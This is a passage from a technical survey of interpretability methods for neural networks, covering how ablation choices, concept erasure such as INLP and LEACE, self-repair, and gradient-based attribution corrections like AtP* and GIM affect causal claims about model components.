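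Conmy and colleagues used compiled models to grade three automated searches for circuits. They defined the correct circuit by zero ablation, but the searches used resampling or an approximation to it, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit by resampling and made every search test connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

One reply is that the choice of ablation is arbitrary only when the question is vague, and that a clear question has one right ablation. To learn what a model needs to produce a behaviour from scratch, a researcher should use zero ablation. To learn how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, given that it will output a name, the researcher should replace activations with their means over sentences that differ only in the relevant names. This is compatible with Miller and colleagues' recommendation that researchers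 decide exactly which task they expect a circuit to perform.

The reply seems right, but naming the type of ablation isn't enough to make the question clear. Mean ablation with an average over general web text would remove nearly as much as zero ablation does, including the signal that a name should come next. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses two means, one over the sentences under test and the other over control sentences without a repeated name, and points out that they answer different questions. The bare claim that a model "uses" a head doesn't specify which question the researcher should ask, either.

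### Why zero and mean ablation can have opposite effects

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, treat each intervention as having its own effect to estimate. They study the features into which a sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activity. Let z be a feature's activity on a prompt, and let g be the amount by which the output rises per unit of that activity. For small changes, zero ablation has the average effect

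−(average of z × average of g) − covariance of z and g

If the replacement is instead the average of z over the same prompts, the first term disappears, leaving only the covariance term. Suppose z is 4 and g is 1 on one prompt, and z is 2 and g is 2 on another. Setting z to zero lowers the output by 4 on both. Setting it to its average, 3, lowers the output by 1 on the first prompt and raises it by 2 on the second, an average rise of 0.5. Both results are correct, although zero ablation makes the feature look helpful and mean ablation makes its variation look slightly harmful.

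In a small 2026 experiment on Gemma-2-2B, the choice of ablation reversed the direction of the effect. A researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on the activity after layer 12 and picked out a feature that responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. Zero-ablating head L12H3 (head 3 of layer 12) cut the feature's activity by 57%, which suggested that this head drives the feature, but mean-ablating the same head raised the feature's activity by 7%.

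Self-repair by later heads can't explain the difference, because only the MLP of layer 12 comes between the head and the feature. The feature probably depends on the head's average output more than on how that output varies. But the researcher computed the average over the test sequences, all of which contained a repetition, so the average may have preserved part of the signal that the feature detects. The mean-ablation result is therefore weak evidence that the head has nothing to do with repetition. Ablating head 6, however, lowered a related feature by about 30% with either method.

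### The size of the disagreement in current work

In an October 2026 audit, *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen found that the choice of replacement changed the size of an ablation's effect but didn't eliminate it. They gave Pythia-410M prompts containing many copies of two symbols and measured how the counts affected its preference between two answer words. For each of four orderings of the symbols, they selected a small set of heads and measured how much of the counts' effect disappeared when they ablated the set. They repeated the test with eight replacement rules. Under the least favourable rule, ablation removed 81%, 52%, 80% and 71% of the counts' effect for the four orderings. All four sets therefore mattered under every rule, but none met the researchers' own standard of 85% under all eight.

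Other results depend more on the choice of ablation. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found and tested circuits for the documentation task by swapping in activity from altered prompts. With mean ablation instead, the accuracy of two circuits, in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, fell to zero, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 92%. The choice of replacement seems to matter more when more connections are ablated. It would therefore matter especially for small circuits, since testing them involves replacing almost everything else.

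In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the choice of ablation determined whether circuits appeared specialised. Under resampling, circuits did slightly better on the range of inputs the researchers had extracted them from than on other ranges, and this advantage was statistically significant in every model. Under mean ablation the advantage was not significant in any model, and under zero ablation it disappeared, reversing in two models. The study concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activity. Its zero-ablation results also depended on what the researchers ablated. In models with at least 410 million parameters, ablating whole components outside the circuit left accuracy between 35% and 90%, while ablating individual connections reduced it to 0.5% or less.

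The replacement value sometimes matters less than the design of the experiment. *Conditional Co-Ablation* measured how well rankings of heads identify the backup heads in GPT-2 small, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored between 0.60 and 0.75, depending on the replacement value. Ranking them by the effect of ablating each one with the name movers already ablated scored between 0.94 and 0.97 across all four replacement values.

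Two experiments can also differ while appearing to use the same ablation. In another October audit, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) examined existing code that was supposed to zero one attention head at a time. An attention layer places its heads' outputs side by side and then multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. The code zeroed a head-sized slice after this mixing, which removed a little of every head's contribution. Huang compared it with correct code on a copying task in GPT-2 small. The two versions' effects were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The difference came from a programming error rather than a choice of method, but the reported result would have looked like an ordinary head ablation.

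### Damage that any disturbance would cause

Even a large effect that appears with several replacements doesn't prove that the removed information mattered. An ablation shifts the residual stream by the difference between the replacement and the component's normal output. Later layers were trained on the residual streams that normally occur, and may perform worse after any shift of that size. The drop in performance would then show that the network is sensitive to changes at that point, regardless of what the component had computed.

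*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, November 2026) tested this possibility in image classifiers that combine attention layers with Mamba layers, which process a sequence using a running state. The researchers mean-ablated one layer at a time and recorded the shift this caused. They then applied the same shift with its entries shuffled, so that (3, 0, −1) might become (0, −1, 3). The shuffled shift has the same length and enters at the same place, but has no relation to what the layer computed. They call the difference between the damage from the real shift and the damage from the shuffled one the content effect, and calculated it for 50,000 images in each model.

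| Model | Mean damage from one real ablation (percentage points) | Largest content effect, in either direction | Content effects relative to damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Swin-T (attention only) | 1.66 | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small (attention only) | 2.10 | 8.75 | 0.91 |

In MambaVision-T, the shuffled shifts did almost exactly as much damage as the real ablations. The average content effect was −0.016 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to 0.016. Location mattered much more, since disturbances of about the same relative size did 0.58 points of damage at one layer and 0.08 at another. Ranking these layers by ablation damage would therefore mostly have ranked them by how sensitive the stream is at each point.

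The results for the other models show that the comparison can detect content, but they need careful interpretation. The last column compares the typical size of the content effects with the typical size of the damage, regardless of sign. Much of DeiT-Small's high value comes from its first layer, where the shuffled shift did 10.1 points of damage and the real ablation only 1.4. Shuffling can move a large value into an entry that is normally small, which makes the control more disruptive than the ablation. Kousar and Zia therefore also reversed the signs of randomly chosen entries, which keeps each entry's magnitude in place, and got the same overall result for MambaVision-T.

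Resampling did at least as much damage as mean ablation at every layer, and significantly more at seven of the twelve. The extra damage doesn't show that resampling removed more information, because resampling also inserts content from another image and causes a larger shift. The difference between two independent values is typically about √2 times as large as one value's distance from the mean.

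MambaVision's layers do compute something important. Removing all six attention layers of MambaVision-T at once lowered performance by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the single ablations. Applying shuffled shifts to the same six layers lowered it by 7.8 points, even when Kousar and Zia used the same shuffling throughout each stage of the network so that shifts that normally reinforce each other still did. Most of the joint damage therefore depended on content. The single ablations did not reveal this damage, which is what one would expect if the layers can compensate for one another.

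### Damage to other tasks

Comparing the ablation of a component with ablations of random components shows whether it matters more than an arbitrary one, but not whether it matters specifically for the task being studied. Huang used half of the copying examples to choose the five most important heads and the other half to test them. Ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, equivalent to cutting its probability by about a third, compared with 0.03 for randomly chosen heads. But ablating the five heads also made the model worse at arithmetic. The effect on copying was larger by 0.14, which is within the usual range for random sets of heads, and this difference shrank to 0.06 in a larger repeat. Four of the five heads were in the first two layers, where damage could easily affect almost any task.

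*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applies the same test to whole circuits on six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions, in five models with up to four billion parameters. For each task, it compares the accuracy lost by ablating that task's circuit with the average accuracy lost by ablating the other tasks' circuits. A gap near zero between the two means the circuit is no more important to its own task than the other circuits are. The table gives the average gaps for circuits found with two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

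| Parts of the circuit | Search method | Gap with zero ablation (percentage points) | Gap with mean ablation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Removing a circuit of heads and MLP layers harmed other tasks nearly as much as the task it was found for. Removing these circuits did more damage than removing random sets of the same size and type, so they passed the usual test of necessity. But they overlapped heavily. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six EAP-IG circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP layers. The shared components may do general processing that every task requires. If so, the model does use them for addition, but removing them reveals little about how it adds.

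The neuron circuits were much more specific but less consistent. With EAP-IG, the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up 4% of the circuit for any one example, compared with 89% for heads and MLP layers. Ablating the recurring neurons can therefore miss information that the model carries in different neurons on different inputs. On the IOI task, removing the recurring neurons didn't reduce accuracy.

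Switching from zero to mean ablation didn't change these conclusions. For circuits of heads and MLP layers, the accuracy losses under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97, so the lack of specificity isn't just a side effect of setting activity to zero. The result doesn't rule out other kinds of general disruption, because replacing many components with their means at once can still create unfamiliar combinations.

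### Dormant pathways

A replacement can also change the output by activating a route that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes this problem for subspace patching, in which a researcher replaces only the part of the activity along a chosen direction with its value from another input.

One network of the kind they describe has three hidden units. Units A and C copy the input, and unit B is always zero. The output is 2B + C, so A has no effect on it. An input of 1 gives hidden units (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5.

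A researcher now runs the network on 1 and patches the direction in which A and B increase equally, using the value from the run on 5. This raises the sum of A and B from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to each. The units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The output changes as if this direction carried the information, although the unpatched network relied entirely on C. Unit A varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while B can affect the output but normally stays at 0. Replacing both A and B with their values from the run on 5 gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1.

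Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the disconnected part of the direction and patching again. In the example, this leaves only B, which is zero on both inputs, so the effect vanishes, which reveals the illusion. If the effect remains about as strong, that is evidence against an illusion. They also recommend comparing how much the connected and disconnected parts vary across normal inputs.

The problem also occurs outside toy networks. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites an IOI experiment by Makelov and colleagues in which patching one direction in an MLP layer's activity lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer raised it by 8%. A larger effect from the part than from the whole is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove an illusion, because a direction that Makelov and colleagues had validated showed the same pattern. Checking how much the patch changes the activity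 doesn't help either, since patching one direction never changes it more than patching the whole layer does.

Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. *Whose Effect Is It?* maintains that the network does not produce the effect itself, since replacing the whole state leaves the dormant part unchanged. The disagreement matters less once we distinguish what can control the model from what produced its original answer. If patching a direction reliably changes the answer, a researcher can use that direction to control the model, and the weights contain a route from it to the output. Showing that the model used this route to produce its original answer also requires evidence that the connected part of the direction varies on ordinary inputs and that the output depends on this variation.

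## Erasing information instead of a component

If a researcher wants to know whether a model uses one kind of information, such as a word's part of speech, ablating a component has two drawbacks. It removes any other information the component writes, and it leaves any copies of the target information that other components write. Concept erasure leaves every component in place and changes the activity at some layer so that a probe can no longer read the concept from it. If two earlier heads both wrote the information into the residual stream, erasing it there removes both copies.

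### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, applied this idea to BERT, the model that fills in missing words. They removed one linguistic property at a time from BERT's final activity and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Their removal method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), has three steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activity.
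2. Remove the directions that the classifier reads. For a single direction w of length 1, this means replacing each activity vector x with x − (w · x)w.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until it does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.

The repetition is necessary because a new classifier can often find other directions that also predict the property.

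Any large change to the activity might hurt performance, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. As a second control, they restored the true labels by attaching a code for its label to each vector and retraining the final step. If accuracy recovers, the missing label is enough to explain the drop.

In the experiment below, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

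| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property erased | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
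| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could easily detect where phrases start and end, yet erasing this information slightly improved BERT's predictions. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance to BERT's predictions was close to zero (0.085). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and the number of removed directions varied greatly, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge. But the phrase-boundary result shows that a model's final step need not depend on information that a probe can easily detect.

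Erasing part-of-speech information had the kind of effect we would expect if BERT used it to decide what sort of word belongs in a gap. When the target word was hidden, accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final".

### Damage from the removal method

The result for grammatical relations is much less convincing. BERT's activity vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing as many random directions did nearly as much damage. Giving the true labels back restored accuracy only to 73.8%, so INLP must have removed other useful information.

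Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with INLP and two gentler methods. For each label, mean projection removes the direction from the average activity of all the other labels to the average for that label. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) also works from averages but makes the smallest change that removes the concept. The table gives BERT's word accuracy after each erasure, with the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions in brackets.

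| Method | Grammatical relation | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% (4.7%) | 14.6% (4.9%) | 73.0% (90.2%) |
| Mean projection | 79.5% (94.0%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 86.9% (94.1%) |
| LEACE | 86.8% (93.7%) | 71.0% (94.0%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those results were not evidence that BERT uses them. With the other methods, targeted removal always did more damage, which supports the claim that BERT uses all three. But these methods also suggest that BERT depends on the properties much less than INLP did. Erasing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points in the original experiment and by about 4 with LEACE.

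The random control is also easier to pass with the gentler methods. Removing 12 random directions out of 768 hardly changes a vector, but the 12 directions that separate parts of speech probably account for much more of its variation. The control therefore matches the number of directions removed but not the size of the disturbance. The shuffled shifts in Kousar and Zia's image-model experiment were designed to match that size.

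### Least-squares concept erasure

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proves that a linear classifier can learn nothing about a concept from the activity if and only if the average activity is the same for every label. "Learn nothing" means that no linear classifier has a lower expected loss than the best one that ignores the activity, for any convex loss, including the losses normally used in training.

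One direction of the proof is short. For a convex loss, replacing every activity vector with the average for its label can't increase a linear classifier's expected loss. If those averages are all equal, the classifier receives the same vector every time and can do no better than a constant guess. Its loss on the original vectors is at least as high, so it can do no better than a constant guess on them either.

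For a concept with two labels, the LEACE formula simplifies to

erased x = x − d × s(x)

where d is the difference between the two labels' average activity. The score s(x) is a linear function of the activity that averages zero overall and differs by exactly 1, on average, between the labels. Subtracting d × s(x) therefore makes the two averages equal. Many scores meet this description, and LEACE uses the one that varies least, which keeps the average squared change as small as possible.

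Suppose the average activation differs between labels along only one coordinate. If that coordinate is uncorrelated with the others, LEACE sets it to its overall average, as mean ablation would. If it is correlated with them, LEACE keeps the part of its variation that the other coordinates predict, since this part is unrelated to the concept.

Belrose and colleagues repeated amnesic probing on BERT with 18 parts of speech. LEACE removed 17 dimensions at a layer, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than chance. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, and LEACE at layer 11. The LEACE result is the better guide to where the information matters, because INLP removed so much else.

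*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that, despite this guarantee, a linear score can still rank examples of one label above examples of the other more often than chance, even when the averages are equal. The guarantee also doesn't cover nonlinear methods. Suppose one unit is always 0 for nouns and is equally often 1 or −1 for verbs. Its average is 0 for both, so LEACE leaves it unchanged, but its absolute value identifies the verbs perfectly.

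Nonlinear erasure is harder. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no tractable method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arise. The method in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) partly succeeds. After erasure, three types of nonlinear probe identified the gender of people in short biographies with 54.3% to 56.8% accuracy, against 53.7% for guessing, while other classifiers could still predict the people's professions about 75% of the time. A different type of probe might identify gender more accurately.

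### How erased information returns

Even when erasure works perfectly at one layer, later layers may recover the information. Elazar and colleagues tested this by erasing coarse part of speech at one layer of BERT and training new probes on all the later layers. When the input words were not masked, erasing at any of the first seven layers reduced the probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 percentage points. Erasing in the second half of the network reduced it by 17 to 46 points.

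The recovery probably happens because the activity still identifies the word, and the word usually reveals its part of speech. Attention heads can also copy information from other positions. Elazar and colleagues did not apply the erasure to the special tokens that BERT adds to each text, so any information stored there remained available.

When the target word was hidden, however, erasing part of speech at the second layer left later probes only 33% to 42% accurate, barely above guessing. Later layers may have had too little information to recover the part of speech, although INLP may also have destroyed other information they needed.

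Erased information can return almost immediately, even with LEACE. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports an experiment that erased one numerical quantity after the first block of a transformer. A new linear probe explained 90.3% of the quantity's variance before the erasure and essentially none afterwards. After the next attention layer, it explained 90.9%, compared with 91.2% without any erasure. According to the study, this doesn't show whether the model computed the original representation again or formed a different one.

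Nonlinear codes provide another route. In the example with nouns and verbs, an MLP layer with two ReLU neurons can compute

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

which a linear probe can read. The information was therefore never missing, only stored in a form that linear erasure doesn't remove.

Training can create a nonlinear code. Belrose and colleagues had wondered whether a model trained under erasure would learn to encode the erased concept nonlinearly. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports an image model that did so. The researchers applied LEACE to information about the image's background at layer 9 while training continued. A new linear probe at that layer scored 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but nonlinear probes scored above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could detect the background again. A language model with frozen weights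 can't adapt in this way, though it may already contain nonlinear codes.

When a vector encodes the same information more than once, this is mainly a problem for methods based on a single probe. According to *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022), a probe may rely on one set of units that encode syntax while the model relies on another, so changing the probe's set doesn't affect the output. The study switches off random units while training the probe, which forces it to use all the informative ones. LEACE avoids the problem for linearly encoded information because it makes the average vector the same for every value of the erased property, but it can't remove copies at positions or layers where it isn't applied.

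Patrawala and colleagues interpret the opposition between neighbouring layers as one layer adding candidate features and the next removing the unsuitable ones. If they are right, the choice of layer also matters because a probe may find a feature that the next layer would remove anyway, and erasing it would change little.

### Erasing at every layer

Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer to stop later layers from using rebuilt information. They call this method concept scrubbing. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) removes too much to be used this way, and applying it at many layers turns the output into gibberish.

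Erasing at layer 1 changes the activity at layer 2, so an eraser fitted to layer 2 of the intact model may no longer equalise the averages there. Belrose and colleagues therefore fitted the erasers in order. They fitted and applied the first layer's eraser, ran the altered activity through that layer, and fitted the next eraser to the result, repeating this to the end of the model.

Loss is in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The last column gives the loss from predicting tokens by their overall frequency alone. Spectral attribute removal (SAL) is an earlier erasure method that does not adjust for correlations within the activity.

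| Model | Intact | Random directions removed | LEACE | SAL | Frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that these models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. The comparison with random removal supports this conclusion, but the size of the effect is uncertain. They observe that SAL alone would have exaggerated the dependence, and LEACE could also exaggerate it, to a lesser degree.

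After LEACE erased part-of-speech information from Pythia-12B, the model did worse than a predictor that ignores context. The missing information can't fully explain this, because a model can predict words by their frequency without using the parts of speech of the surrounding words. The erasure probably also gave later layers misleading or unfamiliar activity, which is the kind of harm Li and Janson call spoofing.

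Even when information is erased at every layer, an MLP layer might still read a nonlinear code and use the result before the next erasure. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) used concept scrubbing to remove syntax from translation models and argued that nonlinear codes should have a negligible effect, because a linear probe could no longer find the syntax in the encoder's final layer. However, a linear probe would miss any code that was still nonlinear in that layer. The study has better evidence that the erasure was selective, since a probe for word-by-word translation, which doesn't require syntax, became only slightly less accurate.

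### Interpreting null and positive results

If erasing a concept makes no difference, the output probably does not depend on the linear form of that concept at that layer. The model may still use the concept elsewhere or rebuild it later. For example, BERT seems to use information about phrase boundaries before the final layer. Erasing it from the final layer did no harm, but when the target word was hidden, erasing the start of phrases at layers 5 and 7, or the end of phrases at layer 6, reduced word accuracy.

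A null result is most informative at the last layer, where no later layer can rebuild the concept. In the experiment by Elazar and colleagues, the only step left after erasure was a linear one, multiplication by the word-embedding matrix. After erasing at an earlier layer, a researcher would at least need to check with new probes, including nonlinear ones, that later layers had not rebuilt the information. Even a null result from erasure at every layer applies only to the encodings that the method can remove.

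If erasure does more harm than a suitable control, the output depends on something in the erased part of the activity. That could be the concept or something correlated with it. For example, a word's grammatical role is correlated with its position in the sentence, so erasing the role also removes some information about position.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma show in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) that correlations in the data can mislead a probe. They trained probes on activity that did not contain the concept but did contain a feature for the model's main task. When the concept and the feature were uncorrelated in the data, the probe scored about 50%, as it should. When they were correlated, the probe appeared to detect the concept. Erasing what this probe found would remove the main-task feature and damage performance, even though the model never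 encoded the concept.

Random directions can't expose this error, because they don't share the correlation. Giving the true labels back is a better check, but it isn't conclusive, because the retrained final step may learn to use the labels in a way the original model never did.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) compared leading methods on completeness, meaning how thoroughly they change the target concept, and selectivity, meaning how well they preserve everything else. Every method showed a trade-off between the two. Methods that changed a concept to a different value were more complete and reliable overall than methods that tried to remove it. A concept can look unused if the erasure is incomplete, or more important than it is if the erasure also changes other information.

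### Recovery from corrupted inputs

Damaging the input text is another way to test whether a model can do without some information. Garg and Beck did this to their attention-only transformers, which had learned to continue intact number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. They replaced between 10% and 90% of the numbers with zeros or wrong values, but always kept the last number so that the correct continuation stayed the same. They counted a sequence as repaired if the model still gave that continuation. They ran similar tests on five pretrained language models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, by deleting, replacing or misspelling words or inserting irrelevant sentences.

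They located the effects of the damage by denoising, which restores the intact run's activity at selected positions. At the first layer of the ten-layer model, restoring a corrupted position changed the right answer's logit about 20 times as much as restoring an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring the intact positions had the larger effect, and near the last layer almost the whole effect was at the position where the model makes its prediction. The pretrained models showed a similar shift.

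Garg and Beck describe this shift as the effects of repair moving through the network. But restoring activity changes the output wherever a remaining difference between the corrupted and intact runs affects it, and they averaged the changes regardless of direction. The shift could therefore also mean that the effects of the damage spread as attention heads copied information between positions.

Other measurements suggest that the models mostly preserved the answer rather than rebuilding the missing numbers. At the prediction position of the ten-layer model, the cosine similarity between the corrupted and intact runs stayed at about 0.95 throughout the network for repaired sequences, but dropped to about 0.40 by the final layer for failed ones. If the model had lost the necessary information and then reconstructed it, we would expect the similarity for repaired sequences to fall and later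 rise.

Traces of the damage also remained. When the wrong numbers were within the sequence's normal range, a probe's score for telling corrupted runs from intact ones rose from 0.60 at the first layer to 0.80 at the last (chance is 0.5). These scores include failed sequences, but the increase is hard to reconcile with a general return to the intact state.

Garg and Beck made all eight heads in one layer attend equally to every earlier token. Accuracy fell only from 67.0% to 65.0% with 30% of the numbers set to zero, and from 22.6% to 22.5% with half of them zeroed. These figures are averages over the ten layers, so they could hide the effect of one important layer. The other nine layers were also intact each time, and may have done the same job or compensated.

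### A Hydra effect for features

McGrath and colleagues measured how later layers restore a logit. Their paper leaves open whether there is also a Hydra effect for features, meaning that when a researcher removes some information from the model's activity, later components write more of that information than they otherwise would.

The corrupted-input study bears only indirectly on this question. It shows that a model can often reach the right answer when part of its evidence is missing. But number sequences are highly redundant. A few intact numbers reveal the rule, and the model may be using those. Garg and Beck did not remove a feature inside the network or test whether any component wrote more of that feature in response.

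Experiments in which erased information returns come closer to showing a Hydra effect, because they track the same information before and after its removal. But they still don't distinguish a later layer's response to the erasure from ordinary redundancy. If a later layer of BERT always writes a word's part of speech into the residual stream, a probe will find it there after an earlier erasure, even if that layer's output hasn't changed. To demonstrate a Hydra effect, a researcher would have to show that the layer writes more about part of speech when the earlier copy is missing.

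The partial restoration that Patrawala and colleagues observed between neighbouring layers is a change of this kind. But they removed a layer's entire contribution and did not show that the restored part carried any particular feature. Later layers can make erased information available again, but it is still unknown whether they do so in response to its absence.

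## Tests that allow for self-repair

A small ablation effect shows that a model does not use a component only if the rest of the model did not react to the ablation and nothing else was doing the same job. Several tests measure one of these conditions instead of assuming it. They require extra computation, and some put the model into an even less normal state than ordinary ablation does.

### Freezing later components

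The most direct way to stop compensation is to prevent later components from responding to the ablation. The researcher stores every component's output during a normal run, then runs the model again with the target ablated and the later components' outputs frozen at their stored values. Freezing everything except the target isolates its direct effect. The researcher can also freeze only the final normalisation factor, or only a few suspected backups.

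Freezing keeps the rest of the model from reacting to the ablation, as the test assumes, and requires little more than one stored run. It does not account for duplicates, because a frozen duplicate still produces its usual output.

The main drawback is that the model enters a mixed state that no input would produce. Suppose a researcher ablates the name movers in GPT-2 small and freezes head 10.7, which lowers the logit of a name that earlier heads have promoted. The frozen head keeps suppressing "Mary" at full strength even though the name movers no longer promote it. The measured loss then includes suppression that would normally have stopped, so it overstates what the name movers added to the final answer.

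*Conditional Co-Ablation* shows how hard such losses are to interpret. With the name movers removed, freezing the eight documented backups reduced the logit difference by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight heads that a gradient method ranked highest reduced it by 1.36, although none of them was a documented backup. The loss was 1.97 for heads chosen because their activity rises and falls with that of the name movers. A large loss shows that the frozen heads' responses mattered when the name movers were removed, but not that the heads are backups.

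### Gradient estimates that correct for cancellation

Testing every component separately is often too expensive. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B has about 2.7 billion neuron activations that a researcher could replace, as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, point out. Attribution patching (AtP) instead estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

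estimated effect = (replacement value − normal value) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes as the component's value changes. The estimate is accurate if the output changes roughly linearly between the two values.

The gradient-based estimate fails when an attention weight is close to its maximum. A small change in the head's query or key then has almost no effect on the weight, so the gradient is near zero, even if the full replacement would move the head's attention elsewhere. Kramár and colleagues correct this by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after them. For all queries and keys together, this takes less compute than two forward passes.

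Their second correction, GradDrop, deals with cancellation between direct and indirect effects. Suppose that replacing a component changes the output by 1.0 directly and by −0.9 through a later layer that compensates, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the compensation by only 10%, the estimated total is 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. GradDrop works as follows:

1. Choose a layer and set the gradient through its output to zero. This is equivalent to freezing that layer at its normal output.
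2. Estimate every component's effect with the altered gradient.
3. Repeat for each of the model's L layers.
4. Add up the absolute values of the estimates and divide by L − 1. The divisor is not L because dropping a component's own layer always gives an estimate of zero.

In a model with 24 layers, dropping the compensating layer in the example gives 1.0, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other 22 gives 0.01. These values sum to 1.22, and dividing by 23 gives about 0.05, so the component is much less likely to be missed. This method needs L backward passes instead of one, although reusing intermediate results roughly halves the computation.

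AtP* is attribution patching with both corrections. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. On one prompt pair, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three important neurons that plain AtP had missed. Two of them had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects, as expected from cancellation, but the third had no direct effect. GradDrop helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt pair.

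AtP* mainly supports the assumption that the test is sensitive enough. It still estimates the total effect of an ordinary replacement, which self-repair may already have reduced. GradDrop partly offsets this by including an estimate with the compensating layer frozen. But Kramár and colleagues recommend checking the top-ranked components by actually replacing them, and a component with a good backup would look unimportant again in that check.

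In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) introduce GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), which is designed to estimate what would happen if several interacting parts changed together. They developed it after finding a form of self-repair inside single attention heads. A head calculates a score for each position, and the softmax function converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If the head gives two positions a weight of 0.5 each and copies the same value from both, removing one score moves all the weight to the other position, so the output stays the same, as in an OR gate.

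The gradient misses both scores for the same reason. Let s be the attention weight on each position and g the rate at which the output rises with that weight. The gradient for the score of position j is

sⱼ × sum over other positions k of sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

If all the heavily weighted positions supply the same information, their values of g are equal and the differences vanish, leaving only positions with tiny weights in the sum.

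GIM makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It recalculates the softmax at a higher temperature, which flattens the weights.
- It treats the scaling factor in each normalisation step as a constant.
- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input.

To see the effect of the first change, suppose the weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and that g is 1 for the first two positions and 0 for the third. The formula gives 0.495 × 0.01, or about 0.005, for the first score. At a temperature of 2, the weights become about 0.467, 0.467 and 0.066, and the formula gives 0.031.

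The halving corrects for double counting. If an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, their product is 180, and setting the input to zero lowers it by 180. The ordinary gradient predicts a drop of 360, because it counts the full effect once through the query and once through the key.

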